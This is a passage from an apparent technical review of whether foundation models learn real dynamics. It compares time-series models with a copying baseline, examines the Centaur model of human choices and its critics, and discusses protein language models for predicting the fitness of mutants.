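| Parroting | none | 2.15 | 0.233 | 0.122 |
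| Chronos | 200 million | 1.68 | 0.297 | 0.173 |
| TimesFM | 500 million | 1.07 | 0.440 | 0.345 |
| Time-MoE | 200 million | 0.92 | 0.377 | 0.354 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 205 million | 0.79 | 0.491 | 0.346 |

Parroting stayed accurate about 28% longer than Chronos and at least twice as long as the other three models, while using about a millionth of the computation Chronos needed. Forecasts from those three models often drifted towards the mean, a flat line that keeps squared error low.

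Chronos did better than parroting with short contexts, apparently because it can also continue a local trend. Two of the large models also had slightly lower short-term errors than parroting on a simulated turbulent flow, but parroting had the lowest error on electrocardiograms and on measurements from coupled electronic circuits.

Zhang and Gilpin conclude that a model that cannot beat parroting has arguably failed to learn the physics of the system. This seems fair as a minimum standard, but passing it would not show that a model had learned the physics, because the model could beat parroting through a better form of copying, such as averaging several good matches.

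### Context length and fractal dimension

A longer context gives the algorithm more stretches to choose from, so the best match is closer. How fast it improves depends on the attractor's fractal dimension d, which for a chaotic system need not be a whole number. The number of points within a small distance ε of a given point grows as ε^d. With L points in the context, about Lε^d of them lie within ε, up to a constant, and the nearest one is at the distance where this number reaches 1:

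Lε^d ≈ 1, so ε ≈ L^(−1/d)

The error one step ahead is, on average, proportional to this distance. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much context on an attractor of dimension 2 and sixteen times as much on one of dimension 4. Zhang and Gilpin measured how quickly the error fell as context grew for each system, and found a rank correlation of about 0.85 between this rate and 1/d, where d is the attractor's dimension.

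Toni Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models' errors on dynamical systems fall as a power of context length, and their paper's title described the models as learning governing principles. Copying from the context produces the same kind of curve without learning any principles, so the curve alone does not show whether the models learned them. Copying does not yet explain the curve for strongly random sources, such as random Markov chains.

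### A small recurrent model

Hemmer and Durstewitz built DynaMix to reproduce a system's long-run behaviour from a context it has never seen. It contains ten small recurrent networks, which they call experts. Each expert has a state z of 30 numbers and updates it by

zₜ = A zₜ₋₁ + W Φ(zₜ₋₁) + h

where A, W and h are learned. Φ leaves 28 of the numbers unchanged and replaces the other two with zero when they are negative, so each expert is almost linear. At every step, a further network compares the current state with the context and decides how much weight to give each expert. The weighted average of their updates becomes the new state, and its first few numbers are the forecast.

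The model has about 10,000 parameters, compared with 200 million for Chronos. It forecasts all the variables together and assumes that a state evolves by a fixed rule. But its form encodes no hypothesis about any particular system, so it is not quite a structured model.

DynaMix was trained on about 600,000 simulated series from 34 chaotic or cyclic systems, each with three variables. In training, it received the true values only every tenth step and ran on its own outputs in between, a method called sparse teacher forcing. This exposed it to its own errors but corrected them before chaos could make them large.

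The main test used 54 other three-variable systems, with 2,000 points of context. Over 10,000 steps, DynaMix scored significantly better on both long-run measures than every large forecasting model in the comparison, including several versions of Chronos. Over ten steps, its forecasts were about as accurate as those of the strongest competitors, so short-term accuracy would have shown little of the long-run difference between them.

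The Lorenz system, a set of three equations derived from a simplified model of convection, illustrates the difference. Its largest Lyapunov exponent, estimated from a simulated series, was 0.87. DynaMix's forecast had an exponent of 0.96, so nearby trajectories separated at about the right rate. Chronos's forecast had an exponent of 0.02, close to zero, the value for a repeating cycle, because Chronos was repeatedly copying one stretch of the context.

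Hemmer and Durstewitz also retrained DynaMix to handle more variables, still using only the 34 three-variable systems, and tested it on a chaotic system with six variables. DynaMix's attractor divergence was 1.93, while four large models scored between 11.0 and 14.5.

Another comparison is between DynaMix and models trained separately on the context of each test system. The table gives medians over the 54 systems. Short-term error is the average error over ten steps, divided by the average change from one point to the next.

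| Model | Attractor divergence | Spectrum distance | Short-term error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaMix, no training on the system | 3.80 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| One expert of the same type | 3.86 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Neural differential equation | 3.43 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Reservoir computer | 1.33 | 0.08 | 0.86 |

A neural differential equation learns the system's rate of change, and a reservoir computer trains only the output weights of a large random recurrent network. The reservoir computer reproduced the attractor best by far but made the worst short-term forecasts. DynaMix recovers much, though far from all, of each system's long-run behaviour. It was competitive on the attractor, but its error on the spectrum was about twice that of any model trained on the system.

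On recorded data, where the true process is unknown, DynaMix usually scored best on the long-run measures. It did so on brain recordings and weather data, although it was trained only on simulations. Chronos was better on all three measures for road traffic.

### Does DynaMix do more than copy?

The two research groups disagree about how DynaMix compares with parroting. Zhang and Gilpin benchmarked DynaMix and found that parroting had lower forecast errors and lower attractor divergence. Parroting also matched the power spectra better in the examples they plotted. Hemmer and Durstewitz regard copying as a failure because a repeating forecast cannot be chaotic, but they did not run the parroting algorithm as a baseline.

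Some of the disagreement probably comes from the set-up. Zhang and Gilpin had every model forecast each variable separately, so DynaMix couldn't use the links between variables as it was designed to. But their 135 test systems come from the same collection as DynaMix's 34 training systems, so DynaMix had probably been trained on some of them.

A forecast can also reproduce long-run statistics by copying. A long enough recording of a chaotic system has the right attractor and spectrum, so a copy of it does too. Zhang and Gilpin prove a version of this for unlimited context. In their forecasts of 9,488 points, parroting tracked differences in fractal dimension between systems better than DynaMix did (a correlation of 0.72 against 0.52), while DynaMix did better on Lyapunov exponents (0.47 against 0.34). Good scores on the attractor and spectrum are therefore weaker evidence of generative structure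 than they seem.

A better test is to start the forecast outside the region the context covers, where parroting would fail because it can only output values already in the context. Hemmer and Durstewitz tried this with three two-variable oscillators. One of them, the Selkov system, describes a chemical reaction that settles into a steady cycle. DynaMix was given one trajectory as context, and its forecasts from starting points outside the region that trajectory covered still moved towards the correct cycle.

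This is the best evidence that DynaMix infers something about the rule of motion. But it consists of plotted examples from simple, non-chaotic systems, with no score across the 54 test systems. Zhang and Gilpin recommend other tests that a model cannot pass by copying, such as inferring a hidden parameter or predicting behaviour under conditions absent from the context.

### Training data and objective

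Even if DynaMix does more than copy, its recurrent architecture may not be the reason. Chronos was trained mostly on ordinary time series, and DynaMix only on dynamical systems. Their training objectives also differed, and the original Chronos forecasts each variable separately.

Hemmer and Durstewitz changed one part of DynaMix at a time. Its performance fell when they replaced sparse teacher forcing with standard training, limited the training data to Lorenz-like systems, or used LSTMs as the experts. They conclude that the architecture, training method and data all matter. *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, a 2026 paper on the same problem, emphasizes the training method more than the particular architecture. The DynaMix ablations don't include a large transformer trained on the same data with the same method, so they cannot separate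 the effect of model size from the effects of the other differences.

Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) control for training data more directly in *Panda*. Their model, Panda, is a transformer with 21 million parameters that processes all the variables of a system together. They trained it on 20,000 chaotic systems that an evolutionary algorithm generated from 129 known ones. They also fine-tuned a Chronos model of about the same size on Panda's training data, and tested the models on about 9,300 new systems.

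| Model | Attractor divergence, 512 points | Attractor divergence, 3,584 points | Squared spectrum distance, 512 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 3.93 | 6.39 | 0.25 |
| Chronos, 20 million, fine-tuned on chaos | 4.72 | 6.05 | 0.29 |
| Chronos, 20 million | 5.99 | 6.94 | 0.37 |
| Chronos, 200 million | 5.12 | 6.47 | 0.28 |

At 512 points, fine-tuning the small Chronos on the new data alone closed about 60% of its gap with Panda in attractor divergence. At 3,584 points, the fine-tuned Chronos was slightly ahead of Panda. Results varied greatly between systems, so the small differences mean little, but much of Panda's apparent architectural advantage evidently comes from its training data.

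The variety of the data matters as well as the amount. When Lai and colleagues kept the total number of training points fixed and increased the number of distinct systems from about 156 to 20,000, errors on new systems fell steadily. More trajectories from a known system add detail about its attractor but provide little information about how other systems behave.

The training objective helps explain how the models fail. Panda and most other transformers for time series eventually drift towards the mean, which Lai and colleagues attribute to losses tied to short-term forecasts. Chronos avoids this because training with cross-entropy teaches it to predict a distribution over possible values instead of their average, but it repeats its context instead. Yet DynaMix also minimises squared error and does not flatten out, probably because sparse teacher forcing means it is never trained to predict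 so far ahead that the mean becomes the best guess.

### Newer forecasting models

Chronos-2 removes one limitation of the original Chronos by using several variables at once. *Chronos-2* (2026) claims that the model implicitly infers coupled dynamics from the context. The paper leaves extracting those couplings from the model's internal representations to future work, so the evidence for the claim is the model's forecasts. In Hemmer and Durstewitz's comparison, DynaMix beat both Chronos-2 and Panda on the long-run measures, even though Panda's training data included variations of some of the test systems. *Position* (2026), which argues for more use of dynamical systems theory in forecasting, still describes DynaMix as the only general forecasting model known to reconstruct new systems from context alone.

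*Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tested Panda on a simulated food chain that can either keep cycling or collapse. Panda predicted several cycles accurately in both cases. Over longer periods, it could not reproduce the attractor and did not reliably detect the collapse. Copying from the context would not have helped it predict the collapse, because a copied forecast can contain a collapse only if the context already does.

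## Predicting human choices with Centaur

Nobody knows the equations behind a person's choices, so researchers cannot compare a model with the true process as they can for a simulated chaotic system. The nearest substitute is a cognitive model, a small structured model that psychologists write for one kind of experiment. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on millions of recorded human choices, predicts choices better than almost all of these cognitive models. Its critics suspect that much of its success comes from patterns in the order of people's choices, and that it makes too little use of information about the task.

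The Rescorla–Wagner model is a typical cognitive model. It describes "bandit" tasks, in which a participant repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from experience how well each pays. The model keeps an estimated value V for each option. After option i pays a reward r, the update is

Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + α(r − Vᵢ)

where α is the learning rate. The probability of choosing option i next is

P(i) = exp(βVᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βVⱼ)

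where a larger β makes the model choose the higher-valued option more consistently. Suppose α is 0.5, β is 2.5 and there are two options, each with a starting value of 0.5. A reward of 1 raises the chosen option's value to 0.75 and the probability of choosing it again to 65%. If it then pays nothing, its value falls to 0.375 and the probability to 42%.

### Training and scores

For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) transcribed 160 psychology experiments into English. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants. Each text gives the instructions followed by the full record of one participant's session, including what they saw, chose and received.

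They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, on these texts. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained only added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Only the participants' choices counted towards the loss, so the model did not have to learn to predict the instructions or the rewards.

For each experiment, 90% of participants supplied the training data and the other 10% supplied the test data. The score is the cross-entropy loss on the participants' choices, computed with teacher forcing. The last three rows of the table come from experiments that were not in the training data.

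| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Known task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Bandit task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a score of 0.56 means the model gave the actual choices a geometric mean probability of about 57%, and 0.44 means about 64%. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment in the comparison.

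The comparison gives Centaur an advantage over the cognitive model. Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all the participants in an experiment, so everyone had the same learning rate in the cognitive model. Psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately. Centaur has no personal parameters either, but it reads the whole session so far and can adjust its predictions to a participant who learns slowly or likes to gamble.

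The three-option result is even harder to interpret. Guessing equally among three options would score 1.10, so the cognitive model did little better than chance. Its parameters came from a different, two-option experiment because the test was about generalisation. A version fitted to the new task would probably have done better.

### Simulated participants

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur in free-running generation on three experiments. They argue that this is a much stronger test than prediction.

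In the first experiment, the horizon task, participants make four choices that the experimenter dictates and then choose freely either once or six times. Trying the less familiar option makes more sense with six free choices left, because participants can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points, compared with 52.78 for people, and favoured the less familiar option to a similar degree. The two averages were statistically equivalent, but the test allowed a difference of up to 3 points, slightly more than the standard deviation among participants (2.90).

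In the second experiment, the two-step task, a first choice affects which options come next. Some people mostly repeat choices that were rewarded, some plan ahead, and others mix the two. Centaur's simulated participants showed the same range, so it had not just learned to imitate an average person.

In the third experiment, participants predicted either other people's moves in economic games or those of an artificial agent with matched statistics. Centaur predicted people's moves correctly 64% of the time and the agent's 35%. The human participants in the original study showed the same pattern.

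### A model that only repeats

Good predictions might not lead to good simulations. Suppose, for example, that one of two buttons always pays and the other never does, and they swap roles every 20 trials. A participant presses the paying button until it fails once, then switches. She repeats her last choice on 19 out of 20 trials (95%).

A model that knows only this rate gives a probability of 0.95 to a repeat and 0.05 to a switch. Its loss per choice is

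−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

Random guessing has a loss of 1 bit, so the model has removed 71% of that loss without using the rewards. She repeats her choice after a reward and switches after a failure, and predicting her choices with that rule gives a loss of zero.

In free-running generation, the repetition model switches on 5% of trials on average, as often as the participant does, but at random moments. Its simulated participants press the paying button only about half the time, while she presses it 95% of the time.

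A reward-learning model can even have a higher loss than this rule. Once the session is under way, the Rescorla–Wagner model with α = 0.5 and β = 2.5 has a loss of about 0.42 bits on her choices, because it predicts more stray switches than she makes. With α = 1 and a very large β, its loss would fall to 0.05 bits. Using one set of parameters for the whole population can therefore make a cognitive model look worse than a rule that ignores rewards, even when a version fitted to the individual would have a much lower loss than the rule.

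### Tests that remove the input

If Centaur relies on such regularities, it should still predict choices well without the task information. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested Centaur with either the task information or the choice history removed. Without the task information, it still beat the cognitive models. On other tasks, without the choice history, it did worse than they did. Xie and Zhu conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from sequential dependencies, meaning that people's choices are partly predictable from their own earlier choices.

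Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the input in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what the participant saw, chose and received.
- They removed everything except the choices themselves, leaving a bare list of key presses.
- They replaced the instructions with a false one, which demanded the letter J at every choice, whatever came before or after it.

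The tests covered the four tasks on which Centaur had best captured human behaviour: a bandit task in which nearby options have related rewards, a judgment task with several cues, a task of learning which trees grow in which garden, and a task of learning from rewards under changing goals. Without the instructions, or with a false instruction, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. It also beat the original Llama on two of them, although Llama had the full input. With only the list of choices, Centaur beat the cognitive models on two tasks.

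Liu and Ding expected that a model that understood the task would fall to chance without the instructions. This expectation is too strict, because much of the task can still be inferred from the record of trials. In the garden task, for example, each trial describes a tree by its leafiness and branchiness, names the garden, and reports how many points the participant got or would have got by planting it. A reader could work out the aim after a few trials.

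The false instruction is also an ambiguous test. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the participant in the record does not always press J, so a good predictor should give the instruction little weight. If Centaur ignores the instruction, it may not understand instructions, but it could equally be relying on the record as better evidence about the participant.

The list of bare choices avoids both problems, since nothing about the task remains. Centaur's two wins in that condition show that choice order alone can be enough to beat a published cognitive model. But these were tasks on which Centaur had done especially well, so it could lose a lot of accuracy and still beat the cognitive model.

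Centaur predicted best with the original input on all four tasks, and its advantage over each altered version was statistically significant. This matters for how far the shortcut explanation can go. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) states the explanation's strongest form as a condition on the data:

Cₜ₊₁ ⊥ {I, S, F} | C₁, …, Cₜ

C is the choices, I the instructions, S what the participant sees and F the feedback. Under the condition, once the earlier choices are known, nothing else helps to predict the next one. If it held, a model could reach its full accuracy from the choices alone. Liu and Ding's results are evidence against the condition, because Centaur did worse in every task when given only the choices.

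However, the altered inputs were also unlike anything in Centaur's training data, which alone could have made its predictions worse. Liu and Ding acknowledge that Centaur may have done better on the original input because it was familiar. A cleaner test would train a separate model on the choices alone, as Gururangan and colleagues did with the hypotheses in natural language inference. This would measure how much the order of choices can predict without relying on unfamiliar input.

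A model might also use a weaker form of the shortcut, in which it locates each choice from the recurring arrangement of stimulus, choice and feedback statements without using their content. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* points out that the two earlier studies covered only four experiments each and did not separate the content of the text from its format.

### Simulations by critics

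Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, compared prediction with free-running simulation on three tasks. They tested two sizes of Centaur, labelled 7B and 80B. These labels must be mistakes, because the paper lists the base models as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, the sizes Binz and colleagues used. Binz and colleagues called the smaller version Minitaur and found that it generalised less reliably than the full model.

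The first task was a bandit with two options, one rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 trials, the probabilities swapped. The comparison models were a Rescorla–Wagner model and a repetition model like the one in the example above.

Centaur predicted the choices in this task better than Llama 70B did. In free-running simulation, however, its switch to the newly better option was weak and varied greatly from run to run. In some runs it settled on one option early and never left it, while in others it chose each option about half the time, as if at random. Llama 70B switched more convincingly.

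Namazova and colleagues generated the data for this task with the Rescorla–Wagner model rather than collecting them from people, using 32 random seeds and the same α and β as in the first example of this section. The Rescorla–Wagner model therefore had the advantage of matching the source exactly, and there was no reason to expect Centaur to reproduce that model's particular curve. But people do switch within several trials of such a change, so the runs in which Centaur never switched are still failures.

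One possible cause is that Centaur's own early choices mislead it. If it happens to pick the same option ten times, the record begins to look like that of a participant who always repeats, so repeating becomes the best prediction. A real participant's record would have included a switch after the rewards changed. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

The second task was the horizon task, with data from 31 people. Centaur predicted the choices of six held-out participants about as well as the Rescorla–Wagner model did. People in this task more often pass up the option that looks best when they have six free choices than when they have one. Centaur's simulations did not show this horizon effect, and its share of best choices did not rise over the six trials as people's did.

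The original paper found human-like exploration in the same task, but the two results may be compatible because they concern different statistics. A simulated participant who favours the unfamiliar option equally in both conditions could match people's average tendency to explore and their total reward, yet show no effect of the horizon. If so, the original check was too coarse to detect the problem.

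The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Centaur's training data. Participants match cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies, and the rule changes without warning. A four-parameter cognitive model that keeps a weight for each rule and shifts the weights after feedback beat Centaur at both prediction and simulation. Centaur's simulated participants were much more likely than people to keep using an old rule after negative feedback or to abandon a correct one after positive feedback.

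Namazova and colleagues fitted this cognitive model to data from 80% of the 375 people who had taken the test, whereas Centaur was not trained on data from any of them. The cognitive models in the original generalisation tests did not have this advantage. The result still limits Centaur's usefulness as a substitute for participants in new experiments, one of the uses its creators propose. Misuse of the model is unlikely to explain the failures, since Marcel Binz, who led the Centaur project, gave the critics feedback on how to run it.

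### Habits that belong to the process

Binz and colleagues seem not to have published a reply to these studies, but their original paper contains both material for a defence and the clearest sign that Centaur's advantage can depend on earlier trials. They estimated a noise ceiling for two experiments, one on gambles and one on choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. A noise ceiling is the best score that seems possible given how inconsistently people answer. Centaur scored well above it because the standard estimate leaves out patterns that run from one trial to the next. When Centaur had to predict each answer without the earlier ones, it only matched the cognitive models, at about half the ceiling.

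So in these two experiments, the whole advantage came from context. But using context is not necessarily a shortcut. Some people are patient and others are not, and a participant's earlier answers show which kind they are. A model that picks this up has learned something true about how the choices arise. The cognitive models that used one set of parameters for everybody could not learn these differences.

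The same is true of habits. People may repeat a choice because it is familiar, alternate for variety, or work through the options in turn. If so, a participant's earlier choices are part of the process that generates later ones, and a cognitive model that omits these sequential dependencies is wrong about the person. The star-shaped graph is different, because looking up the next edge could never reveal which arm to choose.

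A person may keep pressing the same button out of habit or because pressing it still brings a reward, and the two look identical until the rewards change. Using the choice history becomes a shortcut when a model treats reward-driven repetition as habit. The critics' reversal simulations are better evidence of this than the tests that remove input, because the better option changes during the simulations and a model that relies on repetition keeps choosing the old one.

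Response times, which were not in Centaur's training data, also provide evidence in its favour. People generally take longer over less predictable choices, and Centaur's uncertainty about each choice accounted for more of the variation in nearly 4 million response times than the cognitive models' uncertainty did (an R² of 0.87 against 0.77). But a repetition rule might also do fairly well on this test, since people may make habitual choices predictably and fast.

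### Finding what a cognitive model lacks

An uninterpretable model may still help to improve an interpretable one. Binz and colleagues showed this with a task in which participants choose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts rated them positively. The experts differ in reliability. Based on the data, the language model DeepSeek-R1 proposed a strategy of counting the positive ratings and consulting the most reliable expert only to break a tie.

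They wrote this strategy as a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In all of these, the participant had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. They therefore replaced the strict order of the two steps with a weighted average:

score = σ × (reliability-weighted ratings) + (1 − σ) × (number of positive ratings)

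The reliability weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, while the second and third like product B. A scores 1 for any σ, and B scores 2 − 1.25σ. A therefore scores higher under the new formula when σ is above 0.8, whereas the old strategy always selects B.

The old strategy scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the new formula 71.7 on a measure that penalises both poor fit and extra parameters, where lower is better. A rule with two adjustable numbers did as well as a network with 70 billion parameters. The new formula was developed and scored on data from the same small set of participants, so the result needs confirmation on new people. Still, the fault that Centaur exposed is easy to understand, and a psychologist can now test the correction.

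This use of Centaur largely avoids the suspected shortcut. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur's simulations to look for theories of a related task, in which the ratings are numbers. The paper suggests that the simulations remained useful partly because participants got no feedback and the trials were independent. It recommends turning to human participants as an experiment moves further from Centaur's training data.

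Other critics object that even perfect simulations by Centaur would not explain behaviour. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly under simple manipulations or absurd instructions. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) found that other language models, given only a description of the two-step task's structure and no special training on it, could fit behaviour in the task about as well as Centaur. A close fit to behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model works as people do, though it is useful for finding errors in a simpler theory.

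### Hybrid models

A hybrid model keeps the layout of a cognitive model but replaces some of its formulas with small neural networks. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, used this method to find out which assumption of the usual reward-learning models is wrong. (Maria Eckstein is also one of Centaur's authors.)

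Their 862 participants made 617,871 choices among four options whose payoffs, between 1 and 100 points, drifted over time. The researchers first searched for the best conventional model. It had six parameters and included both forgetting and a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice, so it did not omit habits altogether. They then loosened its assumptions one at a time:

- RL-ANN can learn any rule for updating an option's value, but the rule sees only the old value and the latest reward.
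- Context-ANN can also take the values of the other options into account.
- Memory-ANN has a separate memory of past rewards and another of past choices, so it no longer has to summarise the past in one value per option.

The table shows accuracy on 86 new participants (chance is 25%) and two statistics from free-running simulations. A cycle is a run of four trials in which each option occurs once.

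| Model | Predictive accuracy, % | Average length of repeats | Number of cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best conventional model | 60.6 | – | – |
| RL-ANN | 60.8 | 4.5 | 2.68 |
| Context-ANN | 65.4 | 5.5 | 3.87 |
| Memory-ANN | 68.3 | 7.5 | 4.62 |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | 68.3 | – | – |
| People | – | 6.9 | 5.37 |

A more flexible update rule made almost no difference, and the rule that RL-ANN learned was close to the conventional one. Adding the separate memory closed the whole gap with the unrestricted network. Because each model differs from the last in a known way, these comparisons locate the missing structure much more precisely than comparing a cognitive model with Centaur could.

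The simulations also reveal an error that a prediction score would not show. People are more likely to repeat a choice if its reward has just gone up than if it has gone down. The conventional model and RL-ANN do the opposite. They average recent rewards, so for the same latest reward, a lower previous reward reduces the option's value and makes a repeat less likely. Context-ANN and Memory-ANN reproduce the human pattern.

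Eckstein and colleagues could then examine what Memory-ANN had learned. The model converts each reward directly into a value, unlike the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which compares the reward with the option's previous value. Its memory of past rewards changes how strongly the value depends on the size of the reward. This sensitivity also predicted people's response times, which were not in the model's training data.

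Memory-ANN still produces fewer cycles than people, and this evidence comes from a single task. The method also needs a lot of data, since the recurrent network's advantage over the conventional model grew with training set size. The product experiment had fewer than 100 participants, too few to train a flexible network from scratch, so a pretrained model such as Centaur may be a more practical reference.

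## Protein language models and the fitness of mutants

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, which come in 20 standard kinds. Mutations change residues at random, and natural selection removes many of the changes that stop a protein from working. Protein language models learn from databases of surviving sequences, and researchers use the models to predict which further mutations a protein can tolerate. While psychologists can test a model of choice on new participants, researchers can't test a protein model by rerunning the evolution that produced today's proteins.

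The ESM-2 models, which appear in most of the studies below, are transformers with 8 million to 15 billion parameters. In training, they predict randomly masked residues from the residues on both sides. Other protein language models, such as ProGen2, predict each residue from the ones before it. Both kinds minimise cross-entropy loss.

### Scoring a mutant

To score a mutation in a model like ESM-2, researchers mask the residue and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the new residue and the original one:

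score = log [p(new residue | rest of protein) / p(original residue | rest of protein)]

Suppose the original residue is leucine, and the model gives leucine a probability of 0.60, isoleucine 0.15 and proline 0.003. The ratio for a change to isoleucine is 1/4, so the score in base-2 logarithms is −2. For proline the ratio is 1/200 and the score is about −7.6. The model therefore predicts that isoleucine will do much less harm than proline. This is plausible, because isoleucine resembles leucine chemically and proline tends to bend the chain.

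The main benchmark for these predictions, ProteinGym, contains 217 sets of experimental measurements on mutants. *ProtLingo* (2026), which introduces a new protein language model, lists the five kinds of measurement: activity, binding, expression, stability and the fitness of the whole organism. Researchers use "fitness" loosely for all five. The benchmark scores a model by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the model's ranking of the mutants matches the experimental ranking and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The models receive none of the measurements in training.

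### Selection, ancestry and sampling

The likelihood ratio measures fitness only if sequences are common because selection favoured them. *Protein Language Models*, which introduced the AMPLIFY family of models, points out that the case for larger models depends on a similar assumption, that sequence databases accurately represent the fitness landscape.

Sequences can also be common for other reasons. Related species inherit similar proteins from a common ancestor, whether or not other versions would work as well. Biologists sequence some species far more than others. According to the review *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design*, public databases contain a disproportionate number of sequences from model organisms, pathogens and humans.

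In a simple picture, a sequence x appears in the database with a probability proportional to h(x) × exp(f(x)), where f(x) is its fitness and h(x) stands for the effects of ancestry and sampling. The log-likelihood ratio for a mutant x′ is then

log [p(x′)/p(x)] = f(x′) − f(x) + log [h(x′)/h(x)]

Suppose leucine and isoleucine work equally well at some position, but the ancestor of most of the sequenced species happened to have leucine. Of 100 known sequences, 90 have leucine and 10 have isoleucine. A model that matches these frequencies gives the change from leucine to isoleucine a score of log₂(1/9), or about −3.2, although the change does no harm. Selection for leucine could have produced the same frequencies.

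Weinstein, Amin and colleagues prove in *Non-identifiability and the Blessings of Misspecification in Models of Molecular Fitness* that sequence data alone cannot determine fitness. They also argue from real datasets that a model that fit the sequence distribution perfectly would very probably predict fitness poorly. In their view, existing models predict fitness well because the models' form is too simple to fit the distribution exactly. If so, some excess loss could help a model predict fitness.

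Ancestry and sampling are part of the process that generated the database, so a model that learns them has learned part of that process. They are a shortcut only when the model is used to predict fitness, the one part that researchers want to isolate.

There is good evidence that protein language models learn evolutionary relationships between proteins. *Do protein language models learn phylogeny?* found, across 114 datasets of related proteins, that fewer than 10% of the numbers in a model's internal representation could broadly reproduce the evolutionary distances between sequences. Ding and Steinhardt, cited in Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025), *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, found that models give proteins from some species systematically higher likelihoods than the versions from other species, and traced this to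 imbalances in the training data. Comparing a mutant with its original cancels any bias that affects both equally, but not a bias towards mutations that make a protein look more like the version in a heavily sampled species. *Evaluating Pretrained Protein Language Model Embeddings as Proxies for Functional Similarity* reports that accounting for ancestry broadly improves predictions of mutation effects, which suggests that the bias matters in practice.

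### Models of a single protein family

The structured models for this task are much older in design. A researcher collects the known relatives of one protein and lines them up so that corresponding residues share a column. The simplest model then treats each column independently. With N sequences and one extra count for each of the 20 amino acids and the gap symbol, the probability of amino acid a in column i is

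pᵢ(a) = (count of a in column i + 1) / (N + 21)

If 79 of 100 relatives have leucine in a column and 9 have isoleucine, the probabilities are 80/121 and 10/121. The score for changing leucine to isoleucine is log₂(1/8), or −3.

A profile hidden Markov model adds states for inserted and deleted residues. This matters for finding and aligning relatives, but a single substitution usually leaves the alignment unchanged, so the score is nearly the same as the column model's. A Potts model adds a term for every pair of columns:

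log p(x) = Σᵢ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) − log Z

Here hᵢ describes the preferences of one column, Jᵢⱼ describes which residues tend to occur together in columns i and j, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Changing residue a to b at position i gives a score of

hᵢ(b) − hᵢ(a) + Σⱼ [Jᵢⱼ(b, xⱼ) − Jᵢⱼ(a, xⱼ)]

so the same mutation can be harmless in one relative and damaging in another. The column model cannot represent this.

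Even the column model does fairly well. In *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that it had an average correlation of about 0.36 on 154 ProteinGym experiments. Giving less weight to groups of similar relatives, a common correction for uneven sampling, left the average correlation at about 0.36. Either near-duplicates do little harm to this model or the correction does not remove the effects of deeper ancestry.

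*Exploring Zero-Shot Structure-Based Protein Fitness Prediction* (Sharma and Gitter, 2025) compared stronger methods on the full benchmark. The table gives correlations for three of the five kinds of measurement and the average over all five. GEMME uses only an alignment of related proteins, and VESPA was one of the best methods that use only a language model.

| Method | Information used | Binding | Organismal fitness | Stability | Average |
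|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-IF1 | Structure | 0.389 | 0.331 | 0.624 | 0.424 |
| VESPA | Language model | 0.366 | 0.442 | 0.500 | 0.436 |
| GEMME | Alignment | 0.383 | 0.453 | 0.519 | 0.455 |
| SaProt | Language model and structure | 0.379 | 0.373 | 0.592 | 0.458 |
| StructSeq | All three | 0.432 | 0.439 | 0.639 | 0.495 |

GEMME's lead over VESPA is small, so language models have learned much of what an alignment contains. But pretraining on many millions of proteins from every family has not given them a clear advantage over a method that uses data from one family. The combined method has the highest average, which suggests that each source contains information the others lack.

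### Model size and training data

Larger protein language models predict the fitness of mutants better only up to a point. Hou and colleagues report that the ESM-2 models with 650 million and 3 billion parameters beat the one with 15 billion. In the xTrimoPGLM family, the 3-billion-parameter model beats those with 10 and 100 billion, and in ProGen3 the models with 1 and 3 billion beat those with 10 and 46 billion. The larger models have lower training loss in all three families, so lower loss does not guarantee better fitness prediction. *protein lms*, a survey on a researcher's blog (arogozhnikov, 2026), describes the same pattern in ProSST, which also uses protein structure. Its perplexity keeps improving with size, but its fitness predictions are best at about 110 million parameters.

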